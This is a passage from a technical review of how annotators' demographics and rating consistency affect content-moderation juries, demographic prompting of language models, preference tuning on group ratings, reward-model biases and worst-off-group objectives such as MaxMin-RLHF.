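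When Chen and Lee used predicted decisions and assigned moderators to all the comments, with one moderator still deciding each comment, the drop shrank from about 12 points to between 3 and 4, so most of the original drop seems to come from which comments counted toward the score.

The predictions don't fully remove the problem. Chen and Lee adjusted them so that each group's removals would rise with its own toxicity ratings, as in the observed data. If only one Hispanic annotator rated a comment, the adjustment moves the predicted decisions of all Hispanic moderators toward that person's view. The results under majority rules may therefore partly reflect the same artificial effect.

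A better test would score each decision using only the ratings of the moderator's fellow group members. About 12,000 comments have at least two ratings from Black raters and about 18,000 have at least two from LGB raters, which should be enough, but only about 800 have two from Hispanic raters. Chen and Lee report no such test, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 22.5% to 12% for women reflects a real difference in standards. Some of it probably does, since women ask for more removals than men when they judge the same comments.

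This flaw can't explain why Black users fared worst among the racial groups. In the pool matching the US population, Black moderators decided roughly 30% of the comments that counted for Black users, and the link between those decisions and the moderators' own ratings should have raised the figure for Black users.

### A stricter group looks less protected

The way Chen and Lee calculate the reduction may explain much of the gap for Black users. They divide the drop in toxicity by the group's starting average, so a group that rates everything higher shows a smaller percentage reduction from the same removals.

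Suppose one group rates four comments 0, 0, 1 and 3, and a stricter group rates them 1, 1, 2 and 4. Both groups rate the same comment worst, and a moderator removes it. The average rating falls by 0.67 points for both groups, which is a 67% drop for the first group and a 33% drop for the second.

The average rating in the data was 0.99, and Black annotators rated the same comments 0.30 points higher than White annotators. If the averages were about 0.95 for White annotators and 1.25 for Black annotators, an equal drop of 0.16 points would be a 17% reduction for White users and a 13% reduction for Black users. That difference is close to the gap in the simulations. LGB annotators also rated comments 0.28 points higher than others, so an equal drop would be a smaller percentage reduction for them too.

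A gap of this kind would still matter, because Black users would be left with more comments they find toxic. But it would weaken the claim that other moderators overlook the particular comments that Black users object to. Comparing the drops in points, a measure Chen and Lee also define, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Removed speech and real platforms

The simulation does not penalize wrongly removing speech. A team that removed everything a group finds even slightly toxic would get a perfect score for that group, however valuable those comments were to their authors or to other readers. Removing comments at random would not improve the score, since the remaining comments would be just as toxic on average.

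Those authors may belong to groups that moderation is supposed to protect. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Flagged for Being Queer* describes research that found higher toxicity scores for tweets by people from less represented gender groups, probably because algorithms misread language common in queer communities. In Chen and Lee's simulation, removing such a tweet could count as protection. Chen and Lee also excluded non-binary annotators, about 1% of the sample, because there were too few to vary their share in the simulation. The results therefore don't show how non-binary people would fare as users or as authors.

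Chen and Lee didn't observe a platform, and they don't present their figures as estimates for one. The annotators weren't applying any platform's rules, and nobody could appeal their decisions. The study's narrow confidence intervals reflect only random variation between simulated teams, so they don't show whether, for example, the 462 Hispanic annotators judge as other Hispanic people would.

Real moderators also gain experience. Kwan, Yang and Zhang studied user juries on an online platform with buyers and sellers, and found that jurors who were sellers were about 10% more likely than buyers to vote for a seller. This bias shrank by 95% as jurors went from no experience to the median level. The result is a reason to doubt that first-time annotators judge as experienced moderators would, though loyalty among sellers may fade more easily than differences rooted in race or sexuality.

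Moderators on a real platform may also disagree less often. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that one case in seven was disputed. Chen and Lee's annotators disagreed about removal on 46% of the comments. The two figures measure disagreement differently, but changing the moderator pool can affect only decisions on which moderators would disagree.

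## Whether absent jurors can be predicted and whether their judgments are stable

To test majority rules, Chen and Lee had to predict decisions that their moderators never made. Jury learning and the system by Fleisig and colleagues also depend on predicted ratings. All three depend on the assumptions that a model can predict how a person would rate an unseen comment and that the person would give the same rating if asked again.

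### From rating records to written descriptions

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and sorts the models into three families. The oldest assumes that every item has one true label and treats dissent as error by unreliable annotators. A later family gives each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared model, but training each layer requires many ratings from that annotator, and most people in crowdsourced datasets supply few. The third, which includes jury learning, represents each annotator by an embedding, so what a model learns about one person also informs its predictions for similar people. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models use it.

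In demographic prompting, the designer describes a person to a large language model and asks how someone like that would rate the comment. This shortcut requires no training and can be used even for groups that no dataset covers. But everyone with the same description gets the same prediction, which may reflect a stereotype of the group instead of its members' actual judgments.

### Telling a model who is rating

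In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, how a person with certain traits would rate each text. The texts came from five tasks, including toxicity rating in Kumar and colleagues' dataset. For the toxicity data, they tested all 255 combinations of eight traits. They measured agreement with the real annotators using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large misses more than small ones.

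On toxicity, four of the five models did best when given one to three of the annotator's traits. The highest agreement was 0.323, from a Mistral model given the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation, compared with 0.276 with no traits. A Qwen model's agreement rose from 0.157 to 0.294 with age, LGBTQ status and the importance of religion. DeepSeek's model did best with no traits, and no model did best with all eight. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no traits, and adding race lowered a Llama model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

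The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of 255 prompts after seeing the scores. But luck doesn't explain why the scores peaked with so few traits. There are 70 ways to choose four traits and only 56 ways to choose three, so the best score would be more likely to come from a four-trait prompt by chance.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues think including a trait in a prompt helps when the groups within that trait react to the same words. They trained a simple classifier that gives each word a separate weight for each group, then compared the weights. On toxicity, the weights were positively correlated across racial groups (0.25) and between LGBTQ and other annotators (0.21), but slightly negatively correlated between men and women (−0.09). On their account, a longer description is more likely to include traits that give the model conflicting cues. The evidence is only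 correlational, and for two tasks it rests on five traits. If the account is right, prompting works best where groups respond to much the same words, but a jury designer needs it to work where groups respond to different ones.

An average over all annotators can also hide that predictions improve for some groups and worsen for others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ran 23 open models on three tasks and compared each model's predicted distribution of ratings with the real ratings of the group named in the prompt. For models tuned to follow instructions, as chat assistants are, naming a group made little difference on average. But on the offensiveness task, naming the group made these models' predictions less accurate for Black annotators, by the equivalent of shifting about 30% of the ratings one step along a five-point scale. The error increased about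 half as much for Asian annotators and for women.

The table shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating differed from that of all annotators, and how far the instruction-tuned models' ratings moved when the prompt named the group. Both are in points out of 100.

| Group named in the prompt | Real difference | Model's shift |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
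| Asian | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| Men | +0.6 | −0.4 |

The models treated women as more easily offended than other people, but the women were not. For Black annotators, the models shifted their ratings in the right direction but too far. This overshoot alone would not have worsened the fit, because a model that started at the overall average would have been 5.2 points off without the description and 2.8 points off with it. The models probably started too high already, or raised their ratings on the wrong comments.

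Versions of the same models without instruction tuning moved toward every group's ratings, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that the tuning causes the problem. The untuned versions matched annotators less well to begin with, so going back to them would not be much of a solution.

### What a person's own ratings add

Demographic information is more useful when a model learns from real ratings how to interpret it. Zhang and Çöltekin trained a model that turns an annotator's combination of traits into a list of numbers. Training makes two annotators' lists more similar when they give a text the same label and less similar when they disagree. On toxicity, the model's F1 score for individual labels was 0.645. A model with a separate output layer for each annotator scored 0.543, and one trained only on text and majority labels scored 0.486. A model that simply took the traits as yes-or-no inputs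 scored 0.616, so most of the improvement came from having the traits at all.

Even this result may partly reflect the habits of individual annotators, because the same annotators could appear in the training and test data, as in Fleisig and colleagues' study, and a combination of traits may identify one person. The comparison also left out annotator embeddings like those in jury learning.

These studies use different measures, so their scores cannot be ranked directly, but comparisons within studies favor predicting from a person's own ratings. In jury learning, those ratings accounted for more than two thirds of the drop in error. Xu and Jurgens also cite later work by Orlikowski and colleagues in which language models trained with demographic data seemed to rely more on signals specific to each annotator than on group patterns.

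In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured the gain for judgments about requests to an AI system. They had a language model write 11 versions, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, of each of 5,692 prompts from a safety benchmark. From these they selected 150, most of them borderline. Each of 100 annotators in the United States rated all 150 for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 prompts as examples and had it predict each person's ratings of the other 50.

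| What GPT-4.1 had besides the new prompt | Mean absolute error, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.3 |
| Average ratings of 100 other prompts | 25.4 |
| A written summary of the person's values, based on that person's ratings | 23.3 |
| The person's own ratings of 100 other prompts | 19.6 |

Personal ratings reduced the error by 5.8 points, or 23%, compared with average ratings. Random guesses were off by 38.6 points, and the probabilities from WildGuard, a specialized safety classifier, were off by 36.4. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and about 7% when the researchers included interactions between traits.

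Some of the 5.8-point gain may come from learning how strict each person is in general, as with jury learning. Achieving it required 100 ratings from each person, about three times the average in Kumar and colleagues' dataset.

### Would the juror give the same rating again?

Past ratings help predict a juror's judgments only if those judgments are stable. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. For a question with two possible answers, that rate implies that people depart from their usual answer about 15% of the time, so even a perfect model of their views would predict only about 85% of their individual answers correctly.

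Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings used to train language models don't express a preference. Some people answer without having an opinion, and others construct one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers analyzed 44 such cases, but they had selected them because the scores differed, and most concerned small talk or factual questions.

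PluriHarms provides more direct evidence about harm judgments. It has no repeated prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs that they considered the same request in different words. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Large gaps occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about a bank's executives and in 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safeguards. One person rated the reactor requests 100 and 0. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so some gaps may reflect differences that annotators noticed but the researcher missed.

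Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency in three steps:

1. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed.
2. For each annotator, the researchers calculated how much the ratings varied within each theme that had at least five prompts.
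3. They divided this variance by the variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from that person's ratings.

A ratio near 0 means the person rates everything within a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings in general.

Careful judgment can look like instability on this measure. Suppose two people rate five prompts about drugs and five about privacy, and each set runs from mild to severe. The first person rates every drug prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 50, for a ratio of 0. The second rates the prompts in each set 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, for a ratio slightly above 1. The second person counts as highly inconsistent but may be judging each prompt on its merits, and might give the same ratings next week.

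The second person is also more lenient, with an average harm rating of 50 instead of 70. Ghafouri and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where inconsistency and average harm ratings correlated at −0.65. They conclude that unstable judgments bias verdicts toward leniency. But people who rate mild requests as less harmful than severe ones would produce this correlation even if their judgments were perfectly stable, and PluriHarms deliberately varies the severity of similar requests.

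The 18.6% figure is doubtful. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, but the two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both experiments. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably reverse some close verdicts too, and that comparison is missing.

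Ghafouri and colleagues also describe filtering as raising the average rating by 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves' averages. Removing the half with the lower average would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators seems to change a jury's outlook more than its demographics. In a regression on 97 annotators, race, gender, age, education, politics and LGBTQ status barely predicted inconsistency, though in a sample this small a filter could still remove most members of a rare group by chance. The filter would also remove a disproportionate share of permissive annotators, so a jury could become stricter even if its demographic balance stayed the same.

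### What to measure before seating a juror

A designer first needs to know how consistently each person rates the same item. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. To reach 15 to 20 repeats at those rates, each person would have to rate roughly 190 to 400 items. Most annotators in Kumar and colleagues' dataset rated about 20, so testing the jurors in the original demonstration of jury learning this way would require each of them to rate many more items.

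Repeated ratings also show how much a model could improve. If a person's ratings follow a bell curve around a stable view, the smallest possible MAE is the average gap between two ratings of the same item divided by about 1.4. With an average gap of 0.7 on a five-point scale, no model could get below about 0.5, so jury learning's error of 0.61 would be close to the best possible. If the average gap were 0.2, the minimum would be about 0.14, and most of jury learning's error could in principle be avoided.

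The designer should next measure the prediction error on comments for which the juror has a seat, and compare it with the error of a simple model that adjusts only for each person's general strictness.

Across four datasets of harmful language, *Who and What?* (2026) found that annotators' attitudes to the particular item reliably predicted their judgments, while gender and general attitudes did not. A juror who never sees a comment cannot report an attitude to it, which limits how far better survey questions can help.

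Finally, the designer has to check predictions against ratings from people. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.87 for a benchmark on which only language models rated the prompts, under a stated demographic context. Even a high reliability of this kind cannot show that members of those groups would give the same ratings.

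### A predicted opinion is not participation

Even perfect predictions of people's ratings wouldn't give them a share in the decision, just as an accurate election forecast doesn't replace the vote. Unlike people who sit on a jury, those whose ratings are predicted can't refuse to answer, complain that the question is badly put, or change position after hearing the others, and they may never learn of the verdict. Occhipinti and colleagues likewise warn against treating demographic prompting as a substitute for recruiting annotators from the groups concerned.

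The best defense of predicting jurors is that nobody can convene twelve people for each of millions of comments. The realistic alternative is usually a classifier that follows the implicit jury, in which the same people have even less influence. A prediction may also estimate a group's opinion better than a few of its members could. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes a way to test this by asking a language model what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic and comparing its error with that of samples of one to ten human ratings.

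The model could estimate a group's average rating more accurately than a small sample of its members. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 1, the average of *k* randomly chosen members has an expected squared error of 1/*k*. A model that is always off by 0.4 has a squared error of 0.16, which is better than six members (0.167) but worse than seven (0.143).

The reply succeeds if the purpose is to find out what a group thinks and the model's error for that group is small. Demographic prompting did not achieve a small error in predicting Black annotators' judgments of offensiveness. If the purpose is to give people a say, accuracy is not enough, but a platform could still use predictions to extend people's own decisions to comments they haven't rated. Members of the affected groups could choose the jury's composition and threshold, rate a regular sample of new comments, and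 overrule the model when its predictions don't match their judgments.

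## Language models trained on one group's ratings

Ratings can also shape what a chat assistant writes, whereas the systems described so far judge text written by others. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tuned language models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black people, then compared the results. They also varied how they combined the ratings, which often made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used.

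### Ratings of 1,761 responses about gender

The researchers took prompts about gender from existing safety and bias datasets. They generated responses with Wizard-Vicuna-7B, an open model without safety filters, sometimes instructing it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. They selected 1,761 prompt-response pairs.

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for research studies. Each person rated five pairs for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each pair, and on any one dimension they disagreed about roughly 85% of the pairs.

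Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% refers to odds, meaning that a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times a woman's. At that ratio, if 30% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 26% of men would. Race and politics made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, but they did for emotional awareness. The odds of a higher emotional awareness rating were 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals.

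### Direct Preference Optimization

Ali and colleagues trained most of their models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that needs no separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. The loss for one example is

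−log σ(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)

Here *s*⁺ is the logarithm of the factor by which the preferred response's probability has changed, *s*⁻ is the same quantity for the rejected response, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability.

Before training, both scores are 0 and σ gives 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The gap between the scores is then 1.39 and σ gives 0.8, the same values as in the earlier reward model example with an 80% majority. The change in a response's probability therefore acts as an implicit reward.

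The participants had rated responses one at a time, so the researchers paired better-rated responses with worse-rated ones. Only the order of the two ratings matters in each pair. If women rate three responses 2, 3 and 5 for toxicity and men rate them 1, 2 and 4, both groups produce the same pairs and therefore the same model. The models can differ only if women and men rank some responses differently. A general difference in strictness doesn't change the rankings, except where it creates or removes ties at the ends of the scale.

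The pairs are also noisy. Each participant saw five responses drawn at random, so few people can have rated two responses to the same prompt. Most pairs must therefore compare ratings from two different people, and a mild response can rank below a worse one because its rater was stricter.

### How the group-tuned models differed

For each comparison, the two groups supplied equal numbers of ratings. Ali and colleagues tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as yes or no. The table shows the average differences across the seven models, with rough intervals calculated from the published p-values.

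| Ratings used | Outcome | Difference | Rough 95% interval | Ratings available from the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.057 to −0.013 | 2,550 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.012 to 0.086 | 1,040 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.019 to 0.073 | 690 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the same differences appear as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 percentage points. For emotional awareness, this means about five more responses in a hundred passed. The toxicity figure is harder to interpret, because a few responses may have become much less toxic or many may have become slightly less toxic.

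Each effect appeared only in the quality that participants had rated. Models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Models tuned on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.50 for politics and 0.88 for race).

All seven models learned from the same women and the same men, so the intervals don't show how much the result would change with other participants. Tuning models on two random sets of women would show how large a difference arises by chance. This control matters most for the comparison by race. The 690 ratings from Black participants cover only about a third of the 1,761 responses. Unless the researchers matched the responses, the White participants mostly rated different ones, so the two models may differ because of the responses they were trained on as well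 as who rated them.

The paper's results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, give some idea of how much scores vary because of noise in training. Ratings of emotional awareness should hardly affect MMLU scores, yet the versions of a single model tuned on White and Black participants' ratings differed by up to 2.9 percentage points. The differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.2 points over the seven models. The 4.6-point gap in emotional awareness is therefore less likely to be due to training noise, though it could still be due to which participants happened to be recruited.

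People in the same group also often disagreed with each other. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and across groups it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model tuned on women's ratings therefore doesn't learn from a single standard that women share.

### Why aggregation made a bigger difference

Ali and colleagues tested five ways of combining toxicity ratings from all participants. The last column shows how much each method lowered the toxicity score compared with the untuned models.

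| Method | Approximate number of labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One participant's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did (reductions of 0.242 and 0.158). In a separate test, a five-point scale reduced it 22% more than a binary one did (0.242 and 0.198). Neither percentage is comparable with the 18% difference between men and women, because that figure describes the odds of people's ratings, not the behavior of models.

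GPT-4o-mini's toxicity score differed by 0.084 between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote, by 0.044 between the five-point and binary scales, and by 0.035 between women's and men's ratings. Aggregation therefore mattered more than twice as much as the raters' gender. The choice of scale appeared to matter more than gender, but the difference is too small to be sure of, given the interval around the gender gap. The training algorithm mattered most. When Ali and colleagues trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by 0.020.

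The choice of group mattered less partly because different groups' ratings train models toward much the same behavior. Even DPO on ratings of emotional awareness alone lowered toxicity by about 0.146, or 60% of the reduction from DPO on toxicity ratings. All seven models were "uncensored" versions whose safety training had been removed or that never had any. Presumably most people, whatever their gender or politics, prefer civil answers over the worst things such models write. The choice of group might matter more for a model that already answers civilly.

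Majority vote discards a lot of information when three people choose among five options. Suppose they rate a response 1, 4 and 5 for toxicity. No rating has a majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so the label could be any of the three, whereas the rounded average is always 3. This loss of information probably explains why majority vote did barely better than using one person's rating.

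Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that treating it as noise weakens alignment, but their figures suggest a narrower explanation. A rounded average, like a majority vote, leaves one label per response and hides dissent just as thoroughly, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving how toxic people found a response. An average toxicity score can't show whether a minority's objections survived.

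The result for scales has a similar limit. Everyone answered on the five-point scale, and the researchers merged the categories afterwards, dropping neutral answers for the binary version. The 22% figure therefore reflects the effect of discarding detail from answers already given, and asking people a yes-or-no question might have had a different effect. The five-point scale's advantage over the three-point scale was only 0.017. The researchers call this advantage marginal but report almost the same p-value for it (0.0140) as for the binary comparison (0.0141), so one of the two is probably a misprint.

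Keeping every rating also does not give a small group extra influence. Black participants supplied 12.6% of the ratings, and about two thirds of the responses had no rating from a Black participant. Better aggregation can't recover the missing ratings, and giving the existing ratings more influence requires a training loss that weights groups.

### The evaluator's own standard

All these results depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates toxicity and emotional awareness. Its instructions cast it as "a fairness and safety researcher" and define toxic language as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks, especially on cultural, racial or gender groups. They don't specify how much condescension counts as disrespect, so that depends on the model. The researchers openly chose whose ratings to train on, but it is easy to miss that they also chose a standard by using GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator.

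The definition of harm used in an evaluation can decide which model looks safer. Suppose a model tuned on one group's ratings writes crude insults in 2% of its responses and polite condescension in another 10%, while a model tuned on a different group's ratings writes insults in 6% and condescension in another 4%. If the evaluator counts only insults, the first model looks safer (2% versus 6%), but if the evaluator counts both, the second does (10% versus 12%).

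Black participants and conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the responses than White participants and liberals did, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it. Their tendency to give higher ratings can't explain the lower scores, because DPO uses only the order of ratings. They may have had a different idea of emotional awareness, which their models learned and to which GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores.

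Some evidence suggests that language models used as judges match some groups' ratings better than others'. Occhipinti and colleagues also tested their 23 open models without naming any group in the prompt. The models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness matched those of White and college-educated annotators best, and matched those of women and men about equally well. For models tuned to follow instructions, the difference in how closely they matched White and Black annotators was equivalent to shifting about a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale. GPT-4o-mini was not among the 23, but if it shares this pattern, the comparison by race is more doubtful than the one by gender.

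Such leanings may not carry over from one dataset to another. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) examined about 220,000 annotations in five datasets of offensive language. The influence of race was inconsistent across the datasets. Text difficulty, annotators' sensitivity and agreement within groups explained more of the variation than demographic traits did.

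Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against those of two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. This supports large effects, such as the drop of 0.242 in toxicity, more than differences of 3 to 5 points, which could arise if the disputed 15% of scores favored one group's model even slightly. Agreement with experts also does not show that the groups themselves would accept the scores.

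In a better test, women and men would score responses from both models without knowing which model wrote them. If each group found the model tuned on its own ratings less toxic, the tuning would have worked, but neither model would be safer for everyone. If both groups preferred the model tuned on women's ratings, the result would no longer depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard.

### Whose opinions existing reward models reflect

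Developers who use a ready-made reward model also adopt somebody's standard, often without knowing whose. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven open reward models by comparing their scores with public opinion. The main test used 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans and worked in four steps:

1. Give the reward model a question with each possible answer and record the scores.
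2. Convert the scores into percentages, so that higher-scoring answers get larger shares.
3. Measure how far these percentages are from the answers of each of 60 demographic groups.
4. Rank the groups by how closely the model matches them.

How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on which model it was. On the chatbot dataset PRISM, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But when the groups in the Pew surveys were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the rankings were similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were further from some religious groups and from people with more extreme political views.

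The overall scores partly reflect an arbitrary choice of units. If one reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, the conversion to percentages gives them 73% and 27%. If another scores them 5 and 0, the percentages are 99% and 1%. Both models prefer the same answer, but the first looks much better when compared with a group that splits 60 to 40 in favor of that answer.

This could also affect the ranking of groups. A model whose scores differ little spreads its percentages almost evenly, so it will match groups that are divided on most questions better than groups whose members mostly agree. People with extreme political views probably agree with one another more than most groups do, which may explain part of their low rank. Running the audit on a dummy model that gives every answer the same score would show how much this effect contributes to the ranking. The finding that less educated people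 are matched best is also the opposite of Occhipinti and colleagues' result for judges, so neither study supports a general statement about which groups such models match best.

Elle also tested three kinds of prompt that specified which group the reward models should represent. Most of the models did better without the prompts, so a developer can't count on an instruction to correct a reward model's leanings.

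Some of a reward model's leanings come from pretraining, before any annotator is involved. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma models. They used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. One developer had used the same preference data to train two of the reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma. The Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma version to variations of "Love". Over many such prompts, Llama-based models favored words about individual achievement and Gemma-based models favored words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the base models, and it persisted when they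 trained their own reward models on identical data.

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* examined 12 language models tuned with DPO, a form of preference tuning, and found that the tuning could increase existing disparities in how they treat transgender and non-binary people. Only 18 of Ali and colleagues' 1,095 participants used they/them pronouns, too few to test whether tuning a model on their ratings would help.

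Christian and colleagues' method could make group-tuned models easier to compare. It treats the difference between any two language models as an implicit reward, based on how much more probable each response is under one model than under the other. Applying it to the models tuned on women's and men's ratings would identify the responses on which the two models differ most, without using GPT-4o-mini to judge which are toxic. Women and men could then judge those responses themselves.

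## Reward objectives that protect the worst-off group

Tuning one model on women's ratings and another on men's doesn't settle how a single model should respond when the two groups disagree. Developers who train one model on everybody's comparisons usually leave this to the training method. A designer can instead write an objective that gives groups particular weights or adjusts the weights during training.

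### What pooled comparisons add up to

A reward model usually learns from annotators' choices without any information about the annotators. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often.

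Suppose a user asks for a joke about some group, and five annotators compare a crude joke, a mild joke and a refusal. Three like the crude joke best and the refusal least. The other two, who belong to the group, like the mild joke best and the crude joke least.

| Response | Against the crude joke | Against the mild joke | Against the refusal | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude joke | | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
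| Mild joke | 2 of 5 | | 5 of 5 | 70% |
| Refusal | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | | 20% |

The mild joke wins, although three of the five annotators prefer the crude one. Pooling therefore differs from majority vote, and here it helps the minority. But if the refusal were not an option, the crude joke would win three to two. The majority could also make the crude joke win by falsely claiming to like the mild joke least, which would lower the mild joke's score to 40%, below the crude joke's 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this.

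Comparisons can also hide how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The information slightly annoys most customers and greatly helps a few, but a chatbot trained on pooled comparisons learns to leave it out. If people always choose the response they prefer, a slight preference and a strong one produce the same choice, so even unlimited comparisons cannot always show which response has the higher average benefit.

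### Maximizing the lowest score

Now suppose the designer knows how much each group likes three possible responses.

| Response | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average over everyone | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| C | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.04 | −0.2 |

Averaging picks A, the minority's least favorite. A worst-off rule, which picks the response with the highest minimum, chooses B.

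A fixed group weight can have the same effect. If the minority's weight is *w*, the weighted averages are 1 − 2*w* for A, 0.5 − 0.1*w* for B and −0.2 + 1.2*w* for C. Raising the minority's weight from its 20% share to just above 0.26 is enough to select B, the compromise. Above about 0.54, the weighting selects C, the minority's favorite.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built the worst-off rule into reinforcement learning. They look for the language model π that achieves

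max over π of min over *u* of [*R*ᵤ(π) − β · KL(π, π₀)]

Here *R*ᵤ(π) is the average score that group *u*'s reward model gives to the language model's responses. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. Training has five steps:

1. Sort the annotators into a chosen number of groups. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, each reward model then trains on its own members' choices, and the two operations alternate until the groups settle.
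2. Score the language model's responses with every group's reward model.
3. Find the group with the lowest average score.
4. Update the language model to raise that group's score.
5. Return to step 2.

At any moment, the lowest-scoring group has all the weight. Suppose the model in the example starts by giving response A. The minority is worst off, so the first updates make C much more likely and B somewhat more likely. Once C is common enough, the majority becomes the worst-off group and the updates favor A again. After that, A and C each gain from one group's updates and lose from the other's, while B gains from both. Without the penalty, the model would do best by giving B about 92% of the time and C about 8%, which leaves both groups with an average score of about 0.45.

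Chakraborty and colleagues showed that an ordinary reward model predicts a minority's choices poorly. When two groups had equal numbers of annotators, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of that group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and measured how often its responses beat those of the untuned model. By the smaller group's standard, the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 60% of the time, compared with 45% for ordinary training on the ten-to-one data.

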